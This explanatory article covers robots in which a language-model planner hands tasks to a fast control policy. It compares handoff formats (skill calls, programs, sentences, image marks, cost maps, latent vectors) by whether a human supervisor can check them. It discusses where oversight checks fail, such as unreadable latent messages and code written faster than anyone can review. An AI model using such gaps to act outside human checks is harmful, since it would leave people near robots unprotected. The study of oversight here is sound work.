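# Language-model planners and fast control policies in robots: how tasks are handed over and where checks can sit

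## Why planning and motor control run at different speeds

Many robots now run on two neural networks that work at very different speeds. The slower one, the *planner*, is a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, and usually accepts images as well as text. Given a request such as "clear the table" and a view of the room, it works out what the robot should do next, which may take several seconds or longer. The faster one, the *fast policy*, turns camera images and joint readings into motor commands tens or hundreds of times a second. In robotics, a policy is any rule that maps what a robot senses to what it does.

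The *handoff message* is whatever the planner passes to the fast policy. It may be a sentence ("pick up the sponge"), a call to a stored skill, a short program, a mark on an image, or a list of numbers that people can't interpret. The handoff seems like a natural place to check what a robot is about to do, because a person can read a short English sentence every few seconds but can't read motor commands as they are sent. Whether a check there works depends on whether someone can read the message and whether the robot's motion follows from it. It also depends on why the planner and the policy run at different speeds.

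### The control loop

In a control loop, sensors measure the robot's body and its surroundings, a controller computes commands from the measurements, motors carry out the commands, and the cycle repeats. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI*, a survey of the field, that robots face a difficulty chatbots do not, because the world keeps moving while the computer works and a target can be out of date before the robot reaches it.

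How often a control loop must run depends on how fast errors grow. When a rigid pole standing on its end starts to lean, gravity pulls it further over in proportion to the lean. The lean therefore grows exponentially, by a factor of about 2.7 every √(h/g) seconds, where h is the height of the pole's weight and g is the acceleration of gravity. For a height of one metre, that is 0.32 seconds, and a pole that starts at rest with a lean of one degree reaches twenty degrees in about 1.2 seconds. A controller that acts once every two and a half seconds has no chance to catch the pole in that time, while one that acts 83 times a second has nearly a hundred.

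Legged robots are harder to control than poles. In *Claude plays robotics*, a study published by the AI company Anthropic, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) put language models in charge of several robot bodies, including simulated versions of the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, and the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot with 12. The controller has to coordinate all those joints while compensating for gravity, inertia and the forces at the feet, and a tiny mistake can topple the robot unless the controller corrects it immediately.

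A robot arm also needs fast control when it touches things. At ten centimetres a second, it moves about a millimetre in 12 milliseconds and 25 centimetres in two and a half seconds. Neither distance need matter in free air, but if the arm is already touching a tabletop, driving it a millimetre further pushes firmly on the surface, and driving it 25 centimetres further would cause an accident.

### The size of the gap

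According to Berman and colleagues, real-time control of their legged robots requires roughly 83 commands a second, or one every 12 milliseconds. The language models, answering without any written reasoning, produced 0.2 to 0.4 commands a second, or one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. They would have to be some 200 to 400 times faster to control the robots in real time.

The cause lies in how a language model produces output. It generates text one *token* (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and each new token joins the input before the network runs again to produce the next. To a first approximation,

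time per decision = time to read the input + (number of tokens × time per token) + overheads.

The same holds when the tokens stand for movements. *Efficient VLA Inference via Retrieval-Based Speculation and Hardware Acceleration* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common scheme in which one arm action takes seven tokens: three for the change in position, three for the change in rotation and one for the gripper. *HeiSD* (2026) gives timings for OpenVLA, an open model of this kind, on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip. Processing the images takes 8 milliseconds, generating the seven tokens takes 113, and moving data around takes another 53. Each token therefore takes about 16 milliseconds to generate, which is longer than a 12-millisecond cycle.

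Written reasoning makes the delay much longer, because the model has to generate many more tokens before it acts. *DualCoT-VLA* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the same four-billion-parameter model on the same chip with and without it. The model took 76 milliseconds to go straight from image to action, and 3,178 milliseconds when it wrote out its reasoning first.

| What the model does | Time per decision | Times too slow for a 12 ms cycle |
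|---|---|---|
| Four-billion-parameter model, straight to action | 76 ms | 6 |
| OpenVLA, seven action tokens | 174 ms | 14 |
| Four-billion-parameter model, written reasoning first | 3.2 s | 260 |
| Large general model, text only, no reasoning | 2–8 s | 170–660 |
| Large general model, one or two images, no reasoning | 5–15 s | 420–1,250 |
| Large general model, high reasoning setting | 15–60 s | 1,250–5,000 |

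The last three rows come from the logs of Berman and colleagues, who did not run a formal latency study. Their models ran on shared servers, and the delays varied with load. The numbers are rough, but a difference of several hundredfold would still be clear even if they were off by a good deal.

Zhong and colleagues also found a way to keep most of the benefit of reasoning without the delay. They trained the network to encode its reasoning in twenty internal vectors, which it computes in a single pass, and the time per decision fell to 83 milliseconds. An extra module can turn those vectors back into words, but the robot runs without it in normal operation, so a supervisor cannot read the reasoning.

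Better hardware helps, but even small models still have a long way to go. Cheng and colleagues tested seven token-by-token robot models on Nvidia's Thor, an onboard computer for robots, and most barely reached 10 actions a second, while the team takes 60 as the requirement. Their own software and custom circuits sped the models up by at most 7.6 times. Large general models are much slower. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, surprised roboticists with how well it could steer an arm, but Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, reports that it stops for seconds before each movement.

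*The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by the evaluation company Playground, reports that the best language model finishes one in ten of the hardest tasks on a real-robot benchmark, at about 30 minutes per finished task. That figure includes time spent on failed attempts, so a single attempt takes about three minutes. Playground projects that the time per finished task will fall to three minutes within a year if the recent pace of improvement holds. The projected gain comes entirely from fewer failures and doesn't require the model to react faster.

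### How the fast policy keeps up

The most common kind of fast policy is a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), a network that maps camera images and an instruction to robot motions. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) traces the breakthrough to July 2023, when Google announced RT-2. Google had taken a language model that could already handle images and, as Williams recounts, trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations until it output gripper positions and rotations as numbers. A VLA is therefore often built from a language model, but it differs from the planner in its size and in how much it outputs per decision. RT-2 was still too large and slow to be a fast policy. Its largest version, with 55 billion parameters on four chips outside the robot, produced one to three commands a second.

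Later systems got faster partly by using smaller models and partly by predicting several commands at once. An *action chunk* is a short sequence of motor commands that the policy predicts in one pass and then executes. In Boston Dynamics' humanoid Atlas, for example, the policy is a network of 450 million parameters that predicts 48 actions at a time, enough for 1.6 seconds at 30 actions a second. The robot generally carries out the first 24, which takes 0.8 seconds, and then the network predicts again from new images. The network therefore runs only about 1.25 times a second, while the robot receives 30 commands a second, a fairly typical rate for such policies. *FlashVLA* (2026) reports at least 30 commands a second from a single graphics chip, after a redesign of the action-generating step that had taken 75% of the computing time in an earlier model.

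Chunking raises the rate of commands but not the rate of corrections. If the planner issued five seconds' worth of commands at once, a balancing robot would run about 415 commands computed from a single observation, with no correction until the last one had run. Atlas can go 0.8 seconds between observations because its policy outputs only target poses for the hands, feet and torso. Boston Dynamics built the interface for these poses on a model-predictive controller, a program that repeatedly computes the best next movements from a model of the body's physics. That controller keeps the robot upright. Robots often have an even faster control layer like this below the fast policy.

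A robot arm on a fixed base tolerates delay far better than a walking robot does. If no new command arrives, the arm stays where it is, and so does the plate on the counter. Berman and colleagues paused their simulator between the model's answers when the model controlled legs directly, but let it run when the model controlled an arm. They think a stationary arm controlled by a language model is already a plausible product for laboratory automation or light manufacturing. Williams describes an OpenAI employee who had Astra paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap arm and some brushes, a task that allows for pauses. The rate gap rules out direct control for walking robots and for fast or forceful contact, but for slow work at a table it is only a drawback. A planner that controls the arm by itself needs no fast policy, so there is no handoff message to check.

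### Cases at the edge of the definition

A robot separates planning from motor control if a slower process chooses what a faster one does, and the faster one keeps running on its own between choices. Some systems do not fit this definition neatly.

*AR-VLA* (2026) describes a single network with two threads that run at different rates. The faster thread generates actions. The slower one processes images and the instruction at the speed the large vision-language part allows, and stores its latest result for the action thread to read. Training includes results of various ages so that the action thread can work with old ones. The stored result serves as a handoff message, though no person could read it. But the slower thread mainly encodes the scene and the request. It does not obviously choose a next step, so calling it a planner is questionable. Whether a part counts as a planner depends on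 what it does, not on how many networks the system has.

A second awkward case is a language model that writes the controller itself. In one of Berman and colleagues' set-ups, the model writes a Python function that converts sensor readings into motor commands, and the function then runs without the model. Such programs kept the four-legged robot balanced for nearly two seconds, less time than the model would have needed to produce a single answer. The program is itself the fast policy, and the handoff happens once. If the program only called skills that the robot already had, it would instead be a message to another fast policy.

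The language model often stays involved while the robot works. *OpenRUA* (2026) gives a coding agent (a language model that writes and runs software) terminal access to a robot, and the agent builds its own perception and control tools during the task. In the tests in Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), a model practises each task five times, then faces new scenes with only the notes and code it has kept. In both cases, the planner writes some of the software that its later decisions rely on. Checking the handoff therefore means checking software, which is more work than checking a one-sentence instruction.

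The paused simulator falls outside the definition. Simulators commonly pause the physics while the controller computes, then advance it one step. A language model can therefore issue every motor command, because nothing in the simulation changes during a five-second delay. There is only one process, so there is no handoff. Berman and colleagues used the pause deliberately, to estimate what the models could do if they were fast enough.

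The result complicates any explanation of the split based on speed alone. Even with the clock stopped, the models mostly failed when they had to drive the legged robots' joints directly, so they lacked skill as well as speed. The fast policies have the opposite weakness. Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026) observe in *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* that VLAs learn mainly from short recordings and so struggle with long tasks, and that training a language model on robot actions often damages its existing reasoning. Each half is there partly to make up for the other's weaknesses. This difference in skill may disappear before the difference in speed does. By late November 2026, language models held the top two places in Playground's index of robot-control systems, ahead of every dedicated robot model, but they were still slow.

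### Older layered designs and the options form

Roboticists were building controllers in layers long before language models. In 1986 Rodney Brooks of MIT proposed a control system for mobile robots made of simple behaviours stacked on one another. The bottom layer avoided obstacles, the next made the robot wander, and a higher one steered it towards places worth exploring. Each layer connected sensors to motors independently. A higher layer could override signals in a lower one, but the lower one kept working if the higher one sent nothing. Today's fast policies keep that property, which is useful but also a little worrying, because the robot keeps moving even if the planner stops sending instructions.

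Erann Gat's 1998 account of three-layer architectures comes closer to the present arrangement. A controller at the bottom runs tight feedback loops with little or no memory. A sequencer in the middle chooses which of those loops should be active, using a record of what has happened so far. A deliberator at the top looks ahead and does slow work such as searching for a plan. A language-model planner usually acts as both sequencer and deliberator.

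The mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how machines learn from reward. In 1999 Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh defined an *option* as a course of action that lasts for many time steps. It has a set of situations in which it may start, a policy to follow while it lasts, and a rule that gives the probability of stopping in each situation. Hu and colleagues adapt this to language-model planners. Write g for the overall task, oₜ for what the robot observes at time t, h for the planner's record of observations so far, l for the message and a for a motor action. The planner is an upper policy μ that picks a message:

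l ~ μ(l | h, g)

The fast policy is a lower policy π that draws actions given that message:

a ~ π(a | oₜ, l)

The message stays fixed, step after step, until a *termination condition* β(oₜ, t) is met, for example when a timer runs out or a detector reports success. Then the planner picks a new one. When the planner has just chosen, the probability of any particular action is an average over the messages it might have sent:

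P(a | h, g) = Σ π(a | oₜ, l) μ(l | h, g), summed over all messages l.

This formula gives the best argument for oversight at the handoff. The task g appears only in μ, and the planner's output can reach the motors only through l, so a check on l covers everything the planner contributes. But the formula does not require π to depend on l, so it also holds for a fast policy that ignores the planner's message and acts on the camera image alone.

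The version of Hu and colleagues has two further gaps that matter in practice. It does not specify where an option may start, as the original definition did, so the planner may send any message in any situation, including one that the fast policy cannot carry out. Their control loop, as written, also advances the world only while the fast policy is acting, so the planner's decision takes no time, as in the paused simulator. On a physical robot, time passes while the planner works, and the robot must either wait or continue under the old message.

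## Handoffs a person can read: skill calls, programs, sentences and marks on an image

Suppose someone asks a robot to put a mug on the top shelf while another person's hand is resting there. The planner may well detect the hand in its camera image. The format of the handoff message affects both whether the fast policy receives any information about the hand and how likely a supervisor is to notice that the message leaves something out.

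The format also determines which part of the robot turns words into positions, a step roboticists call *grounding*. The step is necessary because a motor command needs coordinates, and a phrase like "the top shelf" doesn't provide them. Gao and colleagues add that the robot needs to do more than identify the right object, since knowing which pixels belong to a mug doesn't tell it where a gripper can hold the mug.

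| Format | A message for the mug task | What supplies the positions |
|---|---|---|
| Skill call | "place mug on top shelf", from a fixed list | The skill |
| Program | Code that looks up the mug and the shelf and computes a point between them and the ceiling | An object detector, plus arithmetic in the program |
| Sentence | "put the mug on the top shelf" | The VLA |
| Mark or path | A crosshair on the mug and a box around the shelf | The planner or an image tool, in two dimensions; the policy adds depth |
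| Cost map | Low cost above the shelf, high cost near the hand | A detector, then a motion solver |

### Skill calls

A skill call is a name from a fixed list, sometimes with an argument such as the object to pick up. Engineers write or train the skill beforehand, and it handles everything else, including where the object is, how to hold it, how fast to move and what to avoid.

Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, introduced the best-known early system of this type, SayCan, on a wheeled robot with one arm. They drew on a library of 551 skills, each with a short English description such as "pick up the sponge". A language model that writes freely might offer to vacuum up a spilled drink in a kitchen that has no vacuum cleaner, so SayCan restricts it to scoring the descriptions on the list. The score is the probability that the model assigns to a description as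 the next line of the plan. SayCan multiplies it by an estimate of the chance that the skill would succeed from the robot's current state:

score = p(description | instruction, steps so far) × p(success | current state, description)

The robot runs the skill with the highest product, adds that skill's description to the plan and scores the list again, until "done" has the highest product.

In a made-up example, a robot faces an empty counter, and the language model gives 0.6 to "pick up the mug" and 0.3 to "find a mug". The success estimates are 0.05 and 0.9, so the products are 0.03 and 0.27, and the robot looks for the mug first. Once a mug is in view, the success estimate for picking it up rises, and that skill has the higher product.

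Ahn and colleagues gave the robot 101 instructions in a mock kitchen and asked people to judge the results. The plan was right for 84% of the instructions, and the robot completed 74%. In a real office kitchen the figures were 81% and 60%. Without the success estimate, the share of correct plans fell to 67%. The drop was steepest, from 64% to 18%, for instructions that depended on the current state of the robot and the room. When the team skipped the planner and gave whole instructions to the robot's policy, the robot completed none.

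SayCan's success estimate mostly doesn't reflect whether a person's hand is on the shelf. SayCan learns the estimate from a reward of 1 when at least two of three people watching a video agree that the robot did what the description asked for, and 0 otherwise. A robot that shoves somebody's fingers aside and sets the mug down has still done what the description asked for. A crowded shelf might lower the estimate, but only because the mug might fall off. A supervisor who reads "place the mug on the top shelf" also sees a correct step, whether or not the shelf is empty.

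A fixed list has one advantage for oversight that richer formats lack, because someone can review all 551 descriptions before switching the robot on and remove any it should never attempt.

Four years on, Google's planner for robots still calls skills, but each skill covers far more. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a model that receives live video and sound and can call *tools*, which are functions that a developer has declared to it by name. A tool may be a navigation routine or an entire VLA. In the mug task, the model might call the navigation tool to reach the shelf, call the VLA with the sentence "put the mug on the top shelf", and then watch the video until the mug is in place before making the next call. In Google's demonstration, the model fetches a bag of popcorn by calling the navigation and arm functions of Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot.

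The sequence depends on the model's estimate of how far a step has progressed. The model assigned video frames to the correct fifth of a task 57.4% of the time. It was better at finding when an event happened, such as a cup becoming full, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds.

Google also tested the model with a person operating the robot remotely in place of the VLA. This works only if a person can understand the messages, and it lets testers tell bad instructions apart from bad execution. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), lists text as the model's only output, so everything the model sends to a tool can at least be displayed as text. In the card, the company also tells users to keep the model out of safety-critical work.

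With a VLA as a tool, though, the fixed list no longer limits much. An inspector can still read the tool names, but "drive to a place" and "run the VLA" cover nearly anything the robot's body can do. The specific action is now described in the sentence sent with the call. The planner can still see the hand in the live video and hold the call back, but this check depends on the planner's judgement (Google has tested a related case), not on the message.

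### Programs

A program can spell out the geometry that a skill name hides. In 2022, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Code as Policies*, showed a code-writing language model a few instructions with matching Python code, then gave it new instructions. An object detector supplied positions, the program did arithmetic with them, and ready-made functions moved the arm. A program of this kind for the mug might read:

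```
mug = find("mug")
shelf = find("top shelf")
goal = shelf.centre + [0, 0, 0.05]   # five centimetres up
pick_up(mug)
place_at(goal)
```

When a planner writes a program, it turns vague words into numbers that a reader can see and question. In examples from Liang and colleagues, "a bit to the right" became ten centimetres, and "faster" became an increase in a speed setting from 0.1 to 0.2. If the planner hands over a sentence instead, the fast policy makes both choices, and no one can look them up.

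The numbers also help the robot complete tasks. In simulated tabletop tests with unfamiliar instructions and objects, programs completed 80% of the multi-step tasks, compared with 64% for a planner that wrote its steps in English. They also completed 62% of the tasks that needed geometry, such as laying blocks along a diagonal, which the English planner couldn't attempt. A policy trained on 30,000 demonstrations did better than the programs on familiar geometry tasks (97% against 89%) but failed almost completely on unfamiliar ones.

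Before running a program, Liang and colleagues' system searched it for import statements, certain reserved names and commands that execute further code. These checks protect the computer, but they would not stop a program that drives a mug into somebody's hand.

The mug program never uses the detector to look for hands, so it runs the same way whether or not a hand is there. A reviewer can at least spot the omission by searching the five lines for any mention of a person. They can also ask for a fix, such as a line before the last one that waits until `find("hand")` comes back empty. But that check would run only once, so the program won't detect a hand that arrives while `place_at` is moving the arm unless someone breaks the motion into short steps and repeats the check between them.

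How readable a program is depends on how much its ready-made functions do. In *CaP-X*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) varied this while having 12 language models write programs for seven simulated tasks, with 100 trials for each task and setting. Some settings offered high-level functions that combined detection, geometry and grasping. Others offered only the components, such as a routine that finds the pixels matching a phrase and another that calculates the joint angles needed to put the gripper at a given point. The models succeeded more often when the functions did more. With only the components and a single attempt, no model matched the 88.5% success rate of programs written by seven of the researchers. This comparison favors the researchers because they could test and debug their programs first.

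Fu and colleagues then built a stronger system, CaP-Agent0, from the same components. In each turn, it generates nine candidate programs, merges them into one, runs that program to completion, and receives error messages and a written description of what changed in the scene. It can also reuse nine helper functions that the researchers' software extracted from earlier successful programs. CaP-Agent0 matched or beat the human-written programs on four of the seven tasks.

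Programs are weakest at handling contact with objects. *Beyond NL2Code* (2026), a survey of code-writing models, attributes the difficulty to a mismatch between code, which is made of discrete symbols, and a robot's movements, which are continuous and uncertain. In *MobiAgent* (2026), a comparison on a simulated mobile robot, a CaP-X program reached the radio it was looking for in all ten trials but completed the task in two.

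Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *On Agentic Manipulation Policies*, kept a newer general model in charge of the arm throughout a task. The model wrote a little code, checked the result and wrote some more. On one of the test suites that Fu and colleagues had used, this approach succeeded in 95.2% of attempts, against 18.2% for CaP-Agent0, though part of that gap must come from the newer model. Weaker models still benefited from ready-made grasping and placing routines, but the strongest did best without them, so the short programs that are easiest to review may go out of use. Replacing the camera images with written descriptions, which had helped in the experiments of Fu and colleagues, cut the success rate of Claude Opus 5.5 from 82.8% to 36.8%. Written descriptions also add a step at which details, such as a hand on a shelf, can be lost.

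Bagherieh and colleagues also report a case similar to the mug task. The robot had to place an object on a shelf whose upper part no camera could see, and a program can only use the positions its detectors return. The arm hit something. The model compared the gripper's expected and actual positions, inferred that there was a second board above the first, and approached from a different angle with a safety margin. The recovery was impressive, but it began with a collision that would have hurt someone if a hand had been there instead of the board.

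*Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), from Anthropic, used a commercial four-legged robot. In August 2025, two teams of Anthropic staff with no robotics expertise tried to program it to fetch a beach ball, one with help from the company's model Claude and one without. In the second phase, Claude Opus 4.7 worked alone, except that a researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first prompt, approved commands and gave permission to move on to each new task.

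The team without Claude had taken 361 minutes on the four tasks that both teams finished, such as connecting to the robot's camera, and the team with Claude had taken 181. Opus 4.7 took 9 minutes and 35 seconds. It averaged 12 minutes and 7 seconds for all five tasks when detecting the ball was included. It wrote 1,045 lines of code, a tenth as much as the team that had used Claude. If it wrote all of them in those twelve minutes, it produced about 86 lines a minute, which is too fast for anyone to review. Approving commands as they come is a much weaker check than reading the program.

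Opus 4.7 failed to fetch the ball. Its program walked the robot round behind the ball and knocked it towards the start, but with poor control. People using a handheld controller had learned to control the ball after some practice, by watching where each push sent it and adjusting the next one. Having to write corrections into the program in advance may have made the task harder, but a researcher with more robotics experience did write a program that fetched the ball, so at least part of the failure was due to Opus 4.7's programming.

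### Sentences

A sentence is the easiest message to read, but it leaves the most decisions to the fast policy. Given "put the mug on the top shelf", a VLA has to find the mug and the shelf and choose a grip, a route and a speed, none of which the message specifies. Designers can leave less to the policy by having each sentence describe a smaller step.

In *RT-H*, Belkhale, Ding and colleagues (2024) used phrases that describe individual movements, such as "move arm forward" and "close gripper". Their network runs twice for each action. It first takes the camera image and the task and produces a phrase. It then takes the image, the task and the phrase and produces changes in the gripper's position and rotation. Lifting the mug to the shelf would produce phrases like "move arm up", "move arm forward" and "open gripper".

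Software generated the training phrases from the robot's own recorded movements. For each movement, it dropped the directions in which the arm had barely moved and named the rest in order of size, which yielded more than 2,500 different phrases. Human labellers had been less reliable, partly because the camera angle misled them about which way the arm was going. Using the phrases improved results by 15% over Google's earlier RT-2 across a range of tasks.

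The phrase "move arm forward" gives the direction but not the object, the distance or the speed, and it is the same whether or not there is a hand in front of the arm. To judge it, a supervisor would also have to watch the camera image, and new phrases can arrive with every action. Belkhale and colleagues describe a trade-off in which finer phrases guide the motion more closely but are harder for the network to predict.

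*Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) uses mid-level commands such as "pick up one piece of lettuce". The planner and the fast policy are separate networks, both starting from the same three-billion-parameter vision-language model. For the mug, the planner would take the images and the request and output "pick up the mug", which the policy would turn into chunks of motor commands. A second later the planner would run again and either repeat the command or move on to "place the mug on the top shelf".

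The planner has to learn which commands the policy can follow. Shi and colleagues recorded people operating the robots remotely, cut the recordings into skills of one to three seconds and labelled each one. They then used another model to generate requests that could have led to each skill, such as "Can you get me something sweet?" for picking up a chocolate bar. Training on these pairs teaches the planner to translate loose human requests into the narrower range of commands the policy can follow.

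#### How a spoken correction enters

If the person by the shelf calls out, "Careful, my hand's there," software in Hi Robot turns the speech into text, and the planner runs at once without waiting for its one-second timer. The planner can interpret the remark using the images, which lets it handle a correction like "that's not trash". It then writes a new command and may add a spoken reply, which the system plays aloud and removes before sending the command to the policy. Once the robot has dealt with the interruption, the person can signal it to return to what it was doing.

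The person talks to the planner, and only the planner sends commands to the policy. If the planner misinterprets the person, the policy gets a wrong command. The planner also has to express the person's correction in words that the policy learned from its recordings. Those included small movements, such as moving one arm to the left, which might be enough, but the policy may not have learned a command to hold still and wait.

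In RT-H, a person can correct the robot without a planner having to interpret the correction. The person supplies a phrase such as "move arm left", which replaces the network's own phrase as input to the second pass. With these interventions, the success rate came close to 100%, and Belkhale and colleagues could then train the network on the corrected phrases. However, the person has to phrase each correction as a robot movement, which someone whose fingers are trapped is unlikely to do.

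#### What else the policy receives

The case for checking the handoff assumed that the task can influence the motors only through the message. This holds in Hi Robot, whose fast policy receives the images, the joint positions and the planner's command, but not the original request. If a checker replaces "place the mug on the top shelf" with "put the mug on the counter", the policy receives no instruction about the shelf.

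RT-H is an exception because its second pass receives the task along with the phrase. Belkhale and colleagues had good reason to include the task, since how far "forward" should go depends on what the robot is trying to do. But a checker who replaces the phrase leaves the original request in place, and the policy can still act on it. Which inputs the policy receives has little to do with how readable the message is, and anyone assessing a system for oversight should ask about them early.

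The robotics company Physical Intelligence, where much of the Hi Robot team worked, later put both jobs into one network. Its 2025 model π0.5 first writes a short subtask, such as "pick up the plate", and then generates motor commands from the images and that subtask. The original request is not an input to the second step, so the assumption holds even within one network. Whether π0.5 contains a planner is debatable. *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (Chen, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) groups it with end-to-end policies that reason before acting. The subtask is readable either way. But the two steps are not independent when they share a network, so if it fails to detect the hand when it writes the subtask, it will probably also fail to detect it when it moves the arm. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) presents a later model from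 the same company as "steerable", a term that emphasizes how well the policy responds to instructions.

### Marks and paths

Words are not enough to identify an object when there are two identical mugs on the table, or when the policy never learned the object's name. A planner that accepts images can solve both problems by giving the object's position in the picture, so the fast policy only has to work out how to get there.

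In HAMSTER (2025), Li, Deng and colleagues trained a vision-language model to draw a path for a robot to follow. Given one image and an instruction, the model returns the path as a list of points in the image and marks where the gripper should open or close. The system draws this path onto the camera image, and a smaller policy with access to depth measurements follows it. Because the planner outputs a path rather than motor commands, it can learn from simulations and from videos without any robot actions. On a real robot, HAMSTER's success rate averaged about 20 percentage points higher than that of OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model, across seven kinds of change from the training conditions. This was a relative gain of about 50%.

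For the mug, the path would be a line that rises from the table to the shelf. A supervisor can understand it at a glance, much faster than they could read a program. But the drawing doesn't show depth, which is essential for judging whether there will be a collision. A line that crosses the hand in the image may pass well in front of it in the room. The gripper and the mug are also wider than the line, so they may hit the hand even when the line appears to clear it.

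In *VP-VLA*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) hand over each subtask with two marks on the overhead camera image. When the task starts, and whenever the gripper opens or closes, a vision-language model names the current subtask, the object to handle and the place to put it. A segmentation model (a network that finds the pixels belonging to a named thing) locates the object and the destination in the image, and software draws a crosshair at the centre of the object and a box around the destination. The fast policy receives the marked image, the unmarked images and the original instruction.

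Their main comparison is with the same VLA without the marks:

| Test | With marks | Without marks |
|---|---|---|
| 24 simulated kitchen tasks | 53.8% | 48.8% |
| Four simulated tabletop tasks | 58.3% | 50.0% |
| Real waste sorting, familiar objects | 87.5% | 80% |
| Real waste sorting, new objects | 85% | 63.3% |
| Real egg picking by colour, familiar colours | 77.1% | 58.3% |
| Real egg picking by colour, new colours | 75.0% | 29.2% |
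| Real egg picking by colour, new positions | 75.0% | 54.2% |

The marks help most with things that are new to the policy, as one would expect if pointing replaces a missing word. In another test, the robot had to place an egg in a given cell of a carton, and a person drew the box by hand. On familiar cells, the policy scored 91% and the text-only version scored 71%, with partial credit for near misses.

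A policy can apparently see a mark and make little use of it. Wang and colleagues also trained their policy to report the coordinates of the marks, and without that training the score on the kitchen tasks fell from 53.8% to 49.4%, barely above the version with no marks. Replacing the crosshair with a plain dot lowered the score to 47.3%. These results raise the question of how closely any policy follows the messages it receives.

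VP-VLA would draw a crosshair on the mug and a box around the top shelf, and the hand would be inside the box. Someone who looked at the marked image would probably notice the hand. This is an advantage over a sentence, because the image shows things the planner never mentioned. VP-VLA shares RT-H's weakness, though. The policy also receives the original instruction, so it would still have the request if someone deleted the box.

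Chen and colleagues argue against settling on one format. They trained a VLA to accept six kinds of command: whole tasks, subtasks ("reach for the carrot"), small movements, paths for the gripper, points in the image, and mixtures of these. All six are text, with pixel coordinates written as numbers. To get enough examples, they used other models to relabel an existing set of robot recordings, which turned 38,000 task descriptions into nearly two million commands.

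A person took the planner's place to test how much the commands could achieve in the best case. Commands had to be at least two seconds apart so that the person couldn't steer the arm directly. The person solved close to 100% of the tasks when allowed to use any kind of command. Limited to one kind, the person did worse, but still better than when the robot received only the plain task description. Points and paths worked best for unfamiliar objects, and small movements worked best for instructions about spatial relations. Subtasks were never the best kind of command, but they were reliable for the parts of a task that resembled the training data.

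Chen and colleagues then gave the job to Gemini 3.0, which received its earlier commands and their results and could switch formats when one failed. In one run, the robot kept mistaking a mushroom for a hammer. A planner limited to subtasks could only send commands to drop the mushroom and reach for the hammer, and the robot made the same mistake. With the other formats available, Gemini sent a command to move right and up to the hammer's handle. In tests on multi-step tasks, the flexible planner did better than the limited one.

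This flexibility would also help with the mug. A planner that has noticed the hand can point to the free end of the shelf, which the instruction "put the mug on the top shelf" doesn't specify. But a supervisor now has six kinds of message to interpret, and some of them specify the robot's movement less exactly than they seem to. When told to "move left", this policy moved left towards an object instead of simply moving left.

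### Constraints and cost maps

All of these messages describe where the robot should go, but they have no natural place for what it should avoid. Two systems by Huang, Wang and colleagues provide one. In VoxPoser (2023), a language model writes code that calls an object detector and fills a three-dimensional grid of the workspace with values, high where the gripper should go and low near anything it should avoid. A motion planner then searches for a good route through the grid. In ReKep (2024), software puts numbered points on the objects in the image, and a vision-language model writes short functions that measure whether the points stand in the right relation, for instance whether the bottom of the mug is above the shelf. A solver finds movements that satisfy the functions and keeps solving as the points move. With either system, the planner could turn "keep ten centimetres away from the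 hand" into numbers that shape the whole motion, which no skill name or crosshair can do. A supervisor would find a coloured map of the grid fairly easy to read, and the functions somewhat harder. The planner still has to include the hand, and the cameras have to keep it in view, or the map will show the space it occupies as free.

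## Handoffs in latent vectors

In the mug task, the planner may detect the hand on the shelf and still output a sentence that omits it. Some designers remove the sentence and have the planner pass on a *latent vector*, a list of numbers from inside the network, which the fast policy learns to use during training. No one assigns a meaning to the individual numbers, so a supervisor can't interpret the message by looking at it.

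### Why designers pass numbers

A latent vector can hold more information than a short sentence. A sentence of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most 166 bits (10 × log₂ 100,000), while a vector of 1,000 numbers at 16 bits each can hold 16,000. Networks use only part of that capacity, but a vector could include details that a short sentence would probably omit, such as the tilt of the mug or the width of the gap beside the hand. A vector is also quicker to produce, because it takes one pass through the network instead of one per token.

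The other attraction is that the planner can learn from the robot's movements. Suppose the policy's command puts the wrist two centimetres away from where a human demonstrator put it. Training works backwards from that error, calculates how each weight in the network contributed to it, and adjusts the weights slightly. If the message is a vector z, the calculation runs through the policy and into the planner:

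∂E/∂θ = ∂E/∂a × ∂a/∂z × ∂z/∂θ

Here E is the error, a is the motor command and θ is the planner's weights. If the message is a sentence, the last factor is useless, because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves the planner's words unchanged and occasionally swaps one word for another, so there is no slope to follow. Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, call this a "non-differentiable wall" between planner and policy. A planner that writes sentences has to learn from separate examples of good sentences, as Hi Robot's does, or by trial and error, which is slower.

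The error in this kind of training depends only on the motor commands, so the training does not reward a vector for being easy to interpret.

### Helix

In February 2025, the humanoid maker Figure put a design of this kind, called *Helix*, on its robots. The planner is a vision-language model with seven billion parameters. Figure calls it System 2 and the fast policy System 1, after psychologists' names for slow and fast thinking. The planner takes a camera image, the positions of the wrists and fingers, and a command in ordinary language, and condenses the information relevant to the task into a single vector. It does this 7 to 9 times a second and stores the newest vector in memory shared with the fast policy.

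The policy has 80 million parameters and runs 200 times a second on its own chip. In each cycle, it takes the newest vector, combines it with features from the latest images, and outputs targets for the wrists, fingers, torso and head. The two networks run independently at different rates, so the policy uses each vector for about 22 to 29 cycles. The vector is always slightly out of date when the policy uses it, and Figure built a matching delay into the training.

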